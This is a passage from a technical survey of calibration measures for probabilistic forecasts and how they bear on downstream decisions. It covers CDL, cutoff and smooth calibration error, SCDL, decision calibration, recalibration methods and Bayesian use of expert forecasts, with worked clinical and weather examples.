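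In a related example, Kleinberg and colleagues start with a constant forecast of 0.5 for an event that happens half the time, which is calibrated. They then move each forecast by a different amount, up to 0.001, towards the outcome that will occur. The ECE jumps from 0 to almost 0.5, because no two forecasts are now the same and the observed frequency for each is 0 or 1. Yet the changes can't make anyone worse off. U-calibration error, which is low here, is the right measure for someone who only wants to avoid harm, but the high ECE is more informative for a developer who could turn these forecasts into near-certain predictions.

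### When costs are lopsided

A small calibration error can do a lot of harm if one kind of mistake is far worse than the other. Rothblum and Yona illustrate this with a system that forecasts a probability of 1 for every patient when the true rate is 1 − α. Thresholds are multiples of 1/m, and the decision maker's is 1 − 1/m, the highest one below 1.

Let α be 0.05 and m be 100. Then 95 percent of patients are ill and the threshold is 0.99, so treating a healthy patient does 99 times as much harm as treating an ill one does good. Someone who trusts the forecast treats everyone. Per patient, the benefit is 0.95 × 1 and the harm is 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, for a net loss of 4. Treating no one would lose nothing, so the regret is 4, or αm − 1. Rothblum and Yona print the regret as at least 1 − αm, but that is the net benefit of treating everyone, which has the opposite sign. The formula αm − 1 applies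 only when α is greater than 1/m. If 99.5 percent of patients were ill, for example, treating everyone would be correct.

This is consistent with the bound of 2 × ECE. The largest difference between two payoffs is 99 here, and 4/99 is about 0.04, well under 0.10. But to decide whether a CDL of 0.04 is small, a reader has to multiply it by the size of their own stakes.

Few medical thresholds are close to 1, but many are close to 0, where the effect is the same. With the utilities for colorectal cancer given earlier, the threshold is 1/90. Suppose a system forecasts a 0 percent chance of cancer for a group in which 5 percent have it. Skipping the procedure avoids an average of 0.95 false alarms per patient but gives up a benefit equivalent to avoiding 0.05 × 89 = 4.45 false alarms, so trusting the forecast causes a net loss equivalent to 3.5 false alarms per patient. The ECE is again only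 0.05. Rothblum and Yona propose adjusting the threshold in anticipation of such errors.

### Why a sample can't reveal the loss

The clinic could easily measure its loss because its system gives only two forecasts. With 500 patients for each forecast, the observed frequencies would typically be within about 0.02 of the true rates. Most AI systems give a different forecast in almost every case, and then the observed frequency after any particular forecast is 0 or 1.

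Bairaktari and colleagues work out how this affects CDL. Suppose each day's true chance of rain is drawn at random between 1/3 and 2/3, and a forecaster announces exactly that chance. These forecasts are calibrated, so their true CDL is zero. When we calculate CDL from a sample of T days alone, no two forecasts are the same, so recalibrating means replacing each forecast with 1 if it rained that day and 0 if it didn't. The recalibrated forecasts then match every outcome, as if the forecaster had known the weather in advance.

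The decision maker with squared losses would then appear to gain (p − y)² each day, where p is the forecast and y is the outcome. Every forecast is at least 1/3 away from both 0 and 1, so the apparent gain is at least 1/9, and it averages about 0.24. The umbrella carrier would appear to gain about 0.42, because trusting the forecasts gives them the right choice on about 58 percent of days, and the "recalibrated" forecasts would give it on every day. Collecting more days doesn't help, because every new day brings a new forecast value. The ECE has the same problem and would come out at about 0.48.

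Bairaktari and colleagues, following Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), say that a good measure should be *actionable*, meaning that a low value guarantees low swap regret for everyone who uses the forecasts. It should also be *testable*, meaning that one can estimate it from a reasonable number of cases.

If people best respond to the exact forecasts, no measure can be testable and also never understate swap regret. The rain sample is itself a set of forecasts and outcomes, and some decision maker has swap regret of at least 1/9 on it. A measure that never understates swap regret must therefore be at least 1/9 on that sample. But a testable measure should be close to zero there, because the sample came from a perfect forecaster. Researchers have tried to avoid this conflict by limiting the corrections they compare against and by changing how the decision maker responds.

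### Limiting the corrections

No one would correct forecasts of 0.41, 0.42 and 0.43 to 0, 1 and 0 on new cases. Rossellini and colleagues allow only monotone corrections, which never reverse the order of two forecasts. Bairaktari and colleagues describe the Rossellini group's measure, the *cutoff calibration error*, as limiting the regret compared with all such corrections. It is the largest total bias over any range of forecasts, divided by the number of cases. Chance errors in neighbouring forecasts mostly cancel out in this total, so for the perfect rain forecaster the measure shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

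Monotone corrections, which keep forecasts in the same order, can fix over- and underconfidence. The overconfident weather forecaster's 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 should have been 0.15, 0.5 and 0.6, and the underconfident one's 0.4 and 0.6 should have been 0.2 and 0.8. Both corrections keep the order, so Bairaktari and colleagues seem too harsh when they object that monotone corrections deal only with forecasts that are too high or too low overall. The restriction does rule out correcting a system that ranks cases wrongly, such as one whose patients with a forecast of 0.3 are ill more often than those with 0.4. Decision makers with few actions still have some protection, since Roth and Shi showed that the full swap regret is at most a multiple of the cutoff error, where the multiple grows with the number of actions.

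*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows which other families of corrections are testable. Each correction in a family raises a set of forecasts above a given threshold. The number of cases needed depends on the VC dimension of these sets, the largest number of points that the sets can divide up in every possible way. If the VC dimension is d, roughly d/ε² cases are enough to estimate the loss to within ε, and any method needs at least about √d.

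When corrections rise with the forecast, each set contains all forecasts above some point. Such a set can't include a lower forecast and leave out a higher one, so d is 1. Corrections that rise and fall are also manageable if the forecasts they raise above any threshold form a limited number of separate ranges.

Perhaps surprisingly, no finite number of cases is enough to rule out a large loss when the possible corrections include all smooth ones. Even if a correction can change no faster than the forecast itself, it can hover around 0.5, going slightly above for one forecast and slightly below for the next. For someone with a threshold of 0.5, these small movements reverse the decision each time. A smooth correction can therefore fit the outcomes of any sample, just as an unrestricted one can.

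The same paper gives a practical reason to prefer monotone corrections. An old procedure called *pool adjacent violators* sorts the outcomes by forecast, then merges neighbouring groups whenever the event happened more often in the group with lower forecasts. If the outcomes in order are 0, 1, 0, 1, it merges the middle two and gives corrected forecasts of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is almost as good for every decision maker as the best monotone correction for that person. A hospital could therefore correct a system once for all its departments without knowing their thresholds.

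### Changing the response

The other approach keeps the comparison with every possible correction but requires that people not act on the last decimal place. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, give an example of why that might help. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster gives a 49.99 percent chance of rain on those days and a 50.01 percent chance on the dry ones. Changing each forecast by 0.01 percentage points would produce a constant 50 percent, which is calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 percent will be wrong every day.

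The average change needed to make forecasts calibrated is called the *distance to calibration*. In the umbrella example, it is at most 0.0001. Hartline and colleagues show that adding random noise to the forecasts can keep the decision loss small when this distance is small. In effect, the noise makes people's decisions change gradually as the original forecasts change. With noise much larger than the gap of 0.02 percentage points, the person would carry the umbrella about as often on dry days as on wet ones and be right about half the time, as with a constant forecast of 50 percent.

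Too little noise leaves the two kinds of day distinguishable, and too much makes the forecasts inaccurate. If the distance to calibration is ε, the right amount of noise brings both ECE and CDL down to the order of √ε. Hartline and colleagues prove that no other way of processing the forecasts can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Because of the square root, a distance of 0.0001 guarantees only an ECE and CDL of the order of 0.01, and a forecaster who learns to minimise the distance and then adds noise can't match the rate of Hu and Wu's algorithm, which minimises CDL directly.

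Bairaktari and colleagues have the decision maker round the forecast before best responding to it. Sorting forecasts into bins is familiar, but here the user also acts on the bins. In the rain example, rounding to the nearest 0.01 would put 10,000 forecasts into about 34 groups, most with about 300 days. The observed frequency in such a group would typically be within 0.03 of the forecast, instead of being 0 or 1. The researchers argue that rounding gives up less than limiting the corrections does. Anyone can round, but whether a monotone correction is good enough depends on what errors the system makes, which the user may not know.

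The simplest measure of this kind is twice the ordinary binned expected calibration error (ECE), which is an upper bound on swap regret. With m bins and T forecasts, rounding adds an error of about 1/m and chance adds about √(m/T). The total error is smallest with about T^(1/3) bins, where it is about 1/T^(1/3).

Their own measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL), exploits the fact that any one threshold is affected by only a few bins. It works as follows:

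1. Round each forecast at random to one of the two nearest multiples of 1/m, with chances that keep the average unchanged. On a grid of eighths, 0.30 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.6 and 0.375 with probability 0.4.
2. For each possible threshold, add up the losses from bins whose forecast and observed frequency are on opposite sides of it, with an allowance of one grid step for rounding. Take the worst threshold.
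3. Repeat this for grids of halves, quarters, eighths and so on. For each grid, take the larger of the loss and the grid step. SCDL is the smallest of these numbers.

The clinic's miscalibrated system has an SCDL of 0.11, using a grid of sixteenths. A user who rounds forecasts the same way, on a grid chosen to suit the SCDL, has a swap regret of at most four times the SCDL.

The table compares how fast each measure shrinks when the forecasts are in fact calibrated.

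| Measure | Whose swap regret it limits | Typical size with T cases |
|---|---|---|
| CDL | Anyone who best responds | Doesn't shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Anyone who best responds, but only against monotone corrections | 1/√T |
| Square root of the smooth calibration error, which is closely tied to the distance to calibration | Anyone who responds suitably | 1/T^(1/4) |
| Binned ECE | Anyone who rounds first | 1/T^(1/3) |
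| SCDL | Anyone who rounds first | At most log T/√T |

Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure that protects every user in this way can shrink faster than 1/√T, so SCDL is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. But because of that factor, log T/√T would fall below 1/T^(1/3) only beyond about 24 million cases if the constants were equal, so the rates alone give a hospital with a few thousand patients no reason to prefer SCDL to binned ECE.

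### The experiments

Bairaktari and colleagues also compared the measures on simulated data. Each case had one feature x, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the chance of the event was α(1 − 2x)² + (1 − α)x. At α = 0 this chance rises in a straight line, and at α = 1 it is U-shaped. They fitted a logistic regression to 500 cases. Such a model can only rise or fall with x, so it becomes badly wrong as α approaches 1. They then estimated each measure from 1,000 cases, with these averages and standard deviations:

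| Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth calibration error | 0.021 ± 0.014 | 0.028 ± 0.013 | 0.027 ± 0.016 | 0.025 ± 0.016 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.030 ± 0.012 | 0.068 ± 0.016 | 0.110 ± 0.016 | 0.136 ± 0.015 |
| Binned ECE (10 bins) | 0.043 ± 0.011 | 0.117 ± 0.015 | 0.140 ± 0.054 | 0.064 ± 0.065 |
| SCDL | 0.016 ± 0.003 | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 0.080 ± 0.014 | 0.076 ± 0.034 |

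SCDL has the smallest standard deviation in the first three columns, and the paper concludes from this that SCDL can be estimated more reliably. But SCDL's values are also smaller than those of binned ECE and cutoff error in those columns, which explains some of the difference. Relative to each measure's average, the standard deviation is smallest for SCDL at α = 0, for binned ECE at α = 0.5, and for cutoff error at α = 0.8 and 1.

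A second experiment tested how well each measure tracks the losses of a decision maker with a threshold of 0.35. Over 200 random values of α, every measure except the smooth calibration error was highly correlated with swap regret. The researchers then reversed the model by replacing each forecast p with 1 − p, so that the best correction was no longer monotone. After this change, cutoff error was no longer correlated with swap regret, SCDL was moderately correlated, and binned ECE was still highly correlated.

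This supports their case against monotone corrections, at least for systems that might rank cases wrongly. It is weaker support for SCDL, since the older and simpler measure tracked the losses better. The test was a hard one for SCDL, because SCDL's guarantee is for people who round forecasts, and the simulated decision maker acted on the exact ones. The test also used only one threshold and one family of artificial data, so it can't show which measure would work best in other settings, such as a hospital's risk model.

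## Weaker conditions under which best response is still justified

HAM10000, a public collection of about 10,000 skin-lesion images, sorts lesions into seven kinds, so a forecast for one lesion is a list of seven probabilities. For every possible user to trust these forecasts safely, the whole list has to be calibrated, meaning that among lesions that receive a particular list, the seven kinds occur in exactly the proportions listed.

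Checking this takes a separate group of patients for each list of probabilities. If a system rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth, it has 11 possible forecasts with two outcomes, 66 with three and 8,008 with seven. At 100 patients per forecast, seven outcomes would need about 800,000 patients. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) points out that the number of distinct forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes, and the data needed grow with it. Giving every patient the same base-rate forecast is always calibrated, so the difficulty is in checking or correcting forecasts that differ between patients.

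But someone who only has to choose between removing a lesion and leaving it alone can't use 8,008 different forecasts. This suggests checking the forecasts only as finely as the decision requires.

### Decision calibration

A forecast is *decision calibrated* for a decision maker if, for each action, its errors average to zero over the cases where that action is the best response. A clinic with a threshold of 0.2 needs two conditions to hold, namely that the average forecast equals the share of patients who are ill among those with forecasts below 0.2, and also among those with forecasts above 0.2. The number of conditions depends on the number of actions, not on how many different forecasts the system gives. With seven outcomes, the average list of probabilities must match the observed proportions of the outcomes within each group of cases that share a best response.

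This version comes from Noarov and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues' original condition takes a set of decision problems and requires the average loss computed from the forecasts to equal the average loss that actually occurs, for every combination of a loss function and a best-response rule from the set. Decision makers facing these problems then know in advance how much they will lose on average, which is useful to a hospital that never learns what happened to many of its patients. They also couldn't do better by using the best-response rule for another problem in the set.

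The two versions agree when the set contains every problem with a given number of actions. For a single decision maker, Noarov and colleagues' version is stronger. Suppose the clinic's system forecasts 0.12 for half its patients and 0.30 for the other half, and the true rates are 0.12 and 0.05. The clinic expects an average loss of 0.60 per untreated patient and 1.00 per treated patient. Its actual losses match, so it meets the original condition for its own losses. But the average loss on the patients it treats would be only 0.25 if it left them untreated.

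The stronger version rules this out, because the forecasts for treated patients must also be right on average. The clinic can then correctly calculate the average loss from each action in each group, including the action it rejected. Since it chose the action with the lowest predicted loss, switching to another action throughout a group can't reduce its loss. So the user of a decision-calibrated forecast has no swap regret.

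### Whom the older kinds of calibration serve

Developers who can't achieve full calibration usually settle for a weaker kind. Zhao and colleagues prove that each kind of calibration is equivalent to their condition for a particular set of decision problems, which shows which decision makers it serves.

| Kind of calibration | What it requires | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | When the highest probability in the list is p, that outcome occurs in a share p of cases | Someone who names an outcome or answers "I don't know", and for whom all wrong answers are equally bad |
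| Classwise | For each outcome separately, it occurs in a share p of the cases that give it probability p | Someone who cares about one outcome and answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know" |
| Full | Cases with the same list have outcomes in those proportions | Everyone |

Few doctors are in the first group. If a system is 60 percent confident that a lesion is a harmless mole, confidence calibration does not determine whether the other 40 percent is mostly melanoma or mostly other harmless growths.

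Classwise calibration can also fail in ordinary decisions. Suppose a doctor removes a lesion if the combined probability of two cancers, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, is above 0.3. The system gives four different forecasts equally often:

| Forecast: melanoma, basal cell | Combined forecast | True rates: melanoma, basal cell | Combined true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.4 |
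| 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4 | 0, 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.8 |

Each cancer's probability is calibrated. For example, lesions with a melanoma forecast of 0.1 are melanoma 20 percent of the time in the first row and never in the second, for an average of 10 percent. But the doctor takes the wrong action in the first three rows. The forecasts are not decision calibrated for this doctor, because they imply that 20 percent of the lesions left in place are cancers, when 40 percent are.

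### The recalibration algorithm

Zhao and colleagues also give an algorithm that corrects an existing system simultaneously for all decision makers with at most K actions. The algorithm needs a set of cases with known outcomes and a tolerance ε for the remaining error.

1. Look for the way of dividing the forecasts into K groups that reveals the largest average errors. Only divisions that could be somebody's best-response regions count.
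2. In each group, calculate the average gap between outcomes and forecasts.
3. Add that gap to every forecast in the group, and adjust any result that is no longer a valid probability.
4. Repeat, since the corrections may have moved some forecasts into other groups. Stop when no division has a total error above ε.

Expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so the boundaries between best-response regions are straight. Straight boundaries can divide the forecasts in far fewer ways than arbitrary ones, so the number of cases needed grows only polynomially with the number of actions and outcomes. Each round of the algorithm lowers the average squared error of the forecasts. This error can't fall below zero, so the algorithm stops after a number of rounds on the order of K/ε². Finding the exact worst division is computationally hard, so in practice the researchers blur the boundaries and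 search by gradient descent.

They tested the method on HAM10000 with an image classifier that was about 90 percent accurate. In one example, a hospital chose between treatment and no treatment, and its actual losses were generally much greater than the forecasts implied. After recalibration, the two almost matched. The researchers then drew 500 random loss functions, each with three actions. About five rounds of the algorithm reduced both the average and the largest gap between expected and actual loss more than Dirichlet calibration, an earlier method, did. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points.

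Losses fell only slightly, so the main benefit was that users would know what loss to expect. Random loss functions also represent medical decisions poorly, since missing a cancer is reliably worse than removing a mole.

The researchers recalibrated standard classifiers with 40,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on 10,000 more. With 1,000 classes, the method still reduced the gap, but by less. It also needed more rounds and was more prone to overfitting. Dirichlet calibration deteriorated much more as the number of classes grew. These results are for image classifiers from 2021 or earlier, so they don't show how far current systems are from decision calibration.

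### Best response as the safest policy

No swap regret is a limited guarantee, because it only means that the decision maker couldn't have done better by replacing an action with another everywhere they took it. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) compares best response with every policy that uses the forecasts. It considers a cautious decision maker who knows the forecasts and that they pass certain calibration tests, but doesn't know the true rates. Many sets of true rates may be consistent with those tests, and the decision maker wants the policy whose average utility is highest in the worst of these cases.

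If the forecasts come with no guarantee, the decision maker should ignore them and take the safest action, while best response is optimal if they are fully calibrated. Kiyani and colleagues prove that best response is already optimal once the forecasts pass the tests for decision calibration, and that passing further tests doesn't change the best policy.

The proof has two parts. First, decision calibration ensures that best response has the same average utility under all the true rates that are still possible. Everyone in an action's group gets the same action, so the group's average utility depends only on its average true rate, which the tests ensure equals its average forecast. Second, it is always possible that the forecasts are exactly right, and then no other policy does better than best response. So every other policy's worst case is no better than the average utility that best response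 guarantees. Further tests rule out some possible rates, but never the possibility that the forecasts are exactly right, so both parts still hold.

Real forecasts pass such tests only approximately. Kiyani and colleagues show that if the average error for each action is at most ε, best response falls short of the best worst-case result by at most an amount proportional to ε, the number of actions and how steeply utility changes with the forecast.

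They call decision calibration a minimal condition for this result, but a weaker condition is enough for the clinic. Treatment costs it 1.00 whether or not the patient is ill, so errors among treated patients don't affect what best response costs. If the clinic knows only that the forecasts for untreated patients are right on average, the same proof shows that best response is its safest policy. This is true even of the clinic that treated people with a 5 percent risk, so best response can be the safest policy for someone who has swap regret.

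### A decision-calibrated forecast that leads to the wrong action

Suppose the clinic's system gives half its patients a forecast of 0.10 and the other half a forecast of 0.18. The loss is still 1 for treating a patient and 5 for leaving an illness untreated.

| Forecast | True rate | Best response | Cost per patient | Cost per patient if treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.25 | Don't treat | 1.25 | 1.00 |
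| 0.18 | 0.03 | Don't treat | 0.15 | 1.00 |

Both forecasts are below the threshold of 0.2, so the clinic treats nobody. The average forecast and the average true rate are both 0.14, which makes the forecasts decision calibrated for this clinic. Its expected and actual losses are both 0.70 per patient. It also has no swap regret, because treating everyone would raise the loss to 1.00 per patient.

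Yet the clinic takes the wrong action for half its patients. Treating only those with a forecast of 0.10 would reduce the average cost to 0.575. No threshold would achieve this, because the system gives the higher-risk group the lower forecast.

The theorem still holds, because the clinic in the theorem doesn't know the true rates. If it treated only the patients with the lower forecast and the forecasts were right, its average cost would be 0.95. If the true rates were instead 0 and 0.28, which also average 0.14, the same policy would cost 1.20 on average. Treating nobody costs 0.70 in all these cases. So best response is the safest policy for someone who knows only that the forecasts are decision calibrated, but it may not be the best one for the actual rates.

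Someone with a record of outcomes may know more than that. If this clinic had followed enough patients to see that the true rates were close to 0.25 and 0.03, it should treat the first group. This is consistent with Kiyani and colleagues' result about further tests, because that result concerns tests that the forecasts pass, and these forecasts would fail a test of calibration at each value.

### One forecast for many users

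A forecaster usually has more than one user. Kiyani and colleagues note that a forecast can be decision calibrated for several people if it passes all of their tests. The five clinics described earlier, with thresholds of 0.10, 0.20, 0.28, 0.32 and 0.70, divide the probability scale into six ranges. If forecast errors average to zero within each range, all five clinics can safely act on the forecasts as if they were true.

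Noarov and colleagues show how to make such forecasts one case at a time, even when an opponent chooses the outcomes. The forecaster lists the groups of cases in which errors should cancel out, and the algorithm keeps the average error small in every group. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding users barely weakens the guarantee. But the running time grows with the number of groups, and the forecaster has to know every user's utilities.

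*Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* shows that the forecaster doesn't need to know users' utilities. When the forecast is a single number, each action is the best response on one unbroken range of forecasts, whatever the user's utilities are. A forecaster can therefore serve every user by keeping errors small on every possible range. Over T rounds, with forecasts limited to multiples of 1/√T, there are at most about T such ranges, and the algorithm can handle that many.

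If the errors had to be zero on every range, this condition would be the same as full calibration, because a range can contain just one forecast value. Small errors are easier to guarantee because many of the gaps within a range cancel out, as they do in the cutoff calibration error.

With two quantities to forecast, the best-response regions are polygons, and there are still few enough to list. With more than two, the number of possible regions grows too fast, so Roth and Shi instead list possible utility functions, rounded to a fine grid. This requires a limit on how many actions users have. Rounding causes a problem because two people with almost the same utilities can respond differently to the same forecast. If the forecast is 0.199, for example, someone with a threshold of 0.198 acts and someone with a threshold of 0.2 does not.

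To avoid this, they assume that people respond smoothly, choosing each action with a probability proportional to exp(η × expected utility). Economists call this *quantal response* and use it to describe people who make small mistakes. The larger η is, the closer quantal response is to exact best response. With η = 10, the clinic would treat 2 percent of patients with a forecast of 0.12, 49 percent at 0.199, 51 percent at 0.201, and 99 percent at 0.30.

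The table shows how fast average swap regret shrinks over T rounds for users with k actions, ignoring logarithms and other constants.

| Users | Quantities forecast | Response | Average swap regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known list | Any number | Exact | √(k/T) |
| Everyone | 1 | Exact | k/√T |
| Everyone | 2 | Exact | k/T^(3/8) |
| Everyone with at most k actions | d, more than 2 | Smooth | √d × k^(3/2)/T^(1/3) |
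| Everyone, through full calibration | d | Exact | 1/T^(1/(2d+1)) |

For a yes-or-no event, Hu and Wu later removed the factor of k from the second row. The last row is the best rate for calibrated forecasts that Roth and Shi could cite in 2024. With ten quantities it is 1/T^(1/21), so reducing regret to 0.1 would take 10²¹ rounds, compared with 1,000 rounds at a rate of 1/T^(1/3). The factors for d and k would raise the 1,000 considerably, but it would remain far below 10²¹. However, the smooth-response algorithm's computing time grows exponentially with the number of quantities.

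### Utilities that aren't linear

All these results require utility to be linear in whatever is being forecast, a condition that failed for the hospital ward with an average of 20 admissions a day. Suppose the ward staffs 20 beds and its daily loss is the square of the difference between beds and admissions. The loss is 0 if 20 patients arrive every day, but 100 a day if 10 and 30 arrive on alternate days.

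A probability for each possible number of admissions would solve this, but with this cost the ward needs only one extra forecast, the average squared number of admissions, which is 400 in the steady case and 500 in the alternating one. The expected cost of staffing *a* beds is the average square, minus 2*a* times the average number of admissions, plus *a*². For 20 beds in the alternating case, this gives 500 − 800 + 400 = 100. The expected cost is linear in the two forecasts, so the earlier results apply.

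*Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025) extends this idea to many families of loss functions, including those of risk-averse people. The difficulty depends on how many extra quantities each family needs. Squared losses over ten outcome variables need only 20. But if the losses can be any function that doesn't change too steeply, the forecaster may have to divide each variable into ten levels and give a probability for every combination, or 10 billion probabilities. The utility functions that economists use for bundles of goods vary in difficulty. The Leontief function, in which the scarcest good determines the value of the whole bundle, is among the hardest.

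Some families need infinitely many quantities, such as people who value each extra unit less after some point that the forecaster doesn't know. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that when people best respond exactly, the data needed must grow with the number of quantities, m, because even checking decision calibration takes at least on the order of √m cases. The proof uses a bias that looks like random noise in a small sample. This bias harms some decision maker whose boundary happens to separate the cases where it is positive from the others.

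If people respond smoothly, the number of cases depends only on the number of actions and the tolerance. Tang and colleagues give an algorithm that corrects an existing system without increasing its squared error. The system gives each user an estimated loss for each action, because nobody could read an infinite list of forecasts. The algorithm guarantees that users would gain little by acting as if they had someone else's loss function from the same family, which is weaker than having no swap regret. The guarantee also applies only to people who minimise average loss, so it doesn't help someone who wants the best result they can count on with 90 percent probability.

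### Forecasts for control systems

A predictive controller, such as one that steers a vehicle, uses forecasts to plan a series of actions, carries out the first, then plans again. The same forecast can call for different plans depending on the vehicle's position and speed. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) shows how this dependence can undermine decision calibration.

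Suppose a system spends half its time in each of two states, and the forecast is always 0.5. The average outcome is 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, so the forecast errors cancel out overall. But suppose a one-unit increase in the outcome raises the value of the controller's plan by one unit in the first state and lowers it by one unit in the second. Then the controller underestimates the plan's average value by 0.1 in both states.

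One remedy is to weight each error by its effect on the value of the chosen plan and require the weighted errors to average to zero. Preciado notes that this is essentially Zhao and colleagues' original condition, extended to a controller whose utilities change with its state. Under this condition, the controller values its own plans correctly on average but can still have swap regret. Checking the two states separately would also have revealed the problem.

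The condition may stop holding if some states become more common, for instance if a vehicle starts at high speed more often. Preciado calculates which additional tests a forecast must pass to remain reliable under a given range of such changes. In a simulation, correcting the forecasts with these weights reduced the controller's expected cost by 2.6 percent. An ordinary correction that had the same number of adjustable parameters but ignored the controller's utilities reduced it by 3.2 percent, and did better in all 200 repetitions. Preciado therefore recommends the weighted condition for checking whether a controller can rely on its forecasts, but does not claim it is a better way to correct them.

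## Choosing an action when the forecast may be wrong

The clinic now suspects that its patients have changed. If its forecasts of 0.12 and 0.30 are still right, trusting them gives an expected loss of 0.80 per patient. If the true rates are 0.25 and 0.60, that loss rises to 1.125, and the clinic would do better to treat everyone, for a loss of 1.00. The clinic should choose between these policies based on what it knows about the system's errors.

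### Recalibrating from past outcomes

A clinic with a long record of forecasts and outcomes can replace each forecast with the frequency of illness observed after it, then choose the best action for that frequency. If the system gives only two forecast values, the clinic can find these frequencies by counting. Most systems rarely repeat a value, so a clinic using one has to pool similar forecasts.

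*Histogram binning* sorts past forecasts into ranges, such as 0.10 to 0.15, and replaces each new forecast with how often the event occurred among past cases in the same range. Wider ranges contain more cases and give steadier frequencies, but they group together patients whose risks may differ.

*Isotonic regression* sets the bin boundaries from the data, merging neighbouring groups when the one with the higher forecast has the lower observed frequency (the pool-adjacent-violators procedure). Suppose 26 percent of patients with a forecast of 0.12 were ill, but only 16 percent of an equal number with a forecast of 0.15. If the clinic used these frequencies directly, it would treat the first group and not the second. Isotonic regression gives both groups a risk of 0.21, so the clinic treats both.

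Simeone also mentions two methods that fit only one or two parameters, so they suit a short record. Temperature scaling moves all forecasts towards 0.5 or all away from it. It can correct overconfidence or underconfidence, but it can't turn the clinic's 0.30 into 0.60. Platt scaling can also shift all the forecasts up or down.

Simeone gives a formula for how many cases a frequency needs. For a yes-or-no outcome, the observed frequency is within r of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of cases is at least

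n = (2 log 2 + log(1/δ)) / (2r²).

At 95 percent confidence, the formula gives about 220 cases for a margin of 0.10 and 880 for a margin of 0.05. Each forecast value or bin needs that many cases, so ten bins would need 8,800 at the narrower margin. The clinic needs that margin for its first group because the true rate of 0.25 is only 0.05 above the threshold. The formula gives a conservative estimate because it has to hold for any true rate. For a rate near 0.25, the usual normal approximation gives about 290 cases instead of 880.

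With fewer cases, the clinic can allow for the uncertainty when it chooses an action. Simeone's method considers every rate within r of the observed frequency, a simple example of a *credal set*, and picks the action with the best worst case. Suppose 33 of 220 patients with a forecast of 0.12 were ill, or 15 percent. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.25. Leaving these patients untreated could cost up to 1.25 each, so the clinic treats them at 1.00 each, although the observed frequency alone suggests that not treating them would cost only 0.75. The clinic can then be 95 percent confident that its average cost won't exceed the worst case it calculated. Sample averages alone give no such assurance, because an action's true average cost is higher than its sample average about half the time.

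A clinic can also recalibrate forecasts while it uses the system. Foster and Hart's *Calibeating* splits the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed frequency, and the refinement part measures how mixed the outcomes are among cases with the same forecast. If the clinic's patients have changed, its system scores 0.267, of which 0.053 is calibration and 0.214 is refinement. That is worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the new base rate of 0.425. But removing the calibration part would lower the score to 0.214, so the forecasts are still informative.

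Foster and Hart's procedure replaces each forecast with the average outcome so far among cases that received it. In the long run this removes the calibration part, whatever order the outcomes come in. *Proper Calibeating* extends the result to other scoring rules if the score changes gradually with the forecast. The score for a clinic with a sharp threshold doesn't meet this condition. Suppose the next patient were ill whenever the running average was below 0.2, and well otherwise. The clinic would leave every ill patient untreated and treat every healthy one, at an average cost of 1.80. Real patients don't arrive in such an order, and the paper shows that a different procedure protects users with sharp thresholds too.

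### Treating the forecast as evidence

A decision maker without a long record of a forecaster's predictions may still have an opinion about how reliable the forecaster is. *Decision Analysis Expert Use* (Morris, 1974) sets out a Bayesian theory of how to use an expert in this situation. The decision maker treats the expert's forecast as evidence, much like a test result, and updates on it according to how reliable they think the expert is.

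Suppose the clinic thinks a forecast of 0.12 is equally likely to still mean a 12 percent chance of illness or to now mean a 25 percent chance. The average is 18.5 percent, just below the threshold, so the clinic doesn't treat. It then follows ten patients with this forecast, and three turn out to be ill.

1. If the rate is 0.12, the probability of this particular sequence of outcomes is 0.12³ × 0.88⁷, or about 0.0007. If the rate is 0.25, it is 0.25³ × 0.75⁷, or about 0.0021.
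2. The higher rate makes the outcomes about three times as likely, so its probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.75.
3. The chance that the next patient with this forecast is ill is now 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.12, or about 0.22. The clinic starts treating.

Ten patients are too few to establish which rate is right, but the clinic can decide without knowing. Treatment is the better choice once the probability of the higher rate exceeds 0.08/0.13, or about 0.62. The clinic can learn so quickly only because it assumed just two possible rates. If that assumption is wrong, the calculation may be wrong too.

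If a user knows what each forecast means, the forecasts' value depends only on how well they separate the cases. *The Comparison and Evaluation of Forecasters* (DeGroot and Fienberg, 1982) compares calibrated forecasters by their *refinement*. One forecaster is at least as refined as another if blurring the first's forecasts could produce the second's. The clinic's original system, which forecasts 0.12 and 0.30, is more refined than one that always forecasts 0.21, and no decision maker would do better with the second system.

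In a 1977 sequel, *Combining Expert Judgments*, Morris proved a simple rule for a calibrated expert who forecasts a continuous quantity. The decision maker multiplies their own probabilities by the expert's and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that multiplying cannot account for beliefs about how much the two assessments depend on each other.

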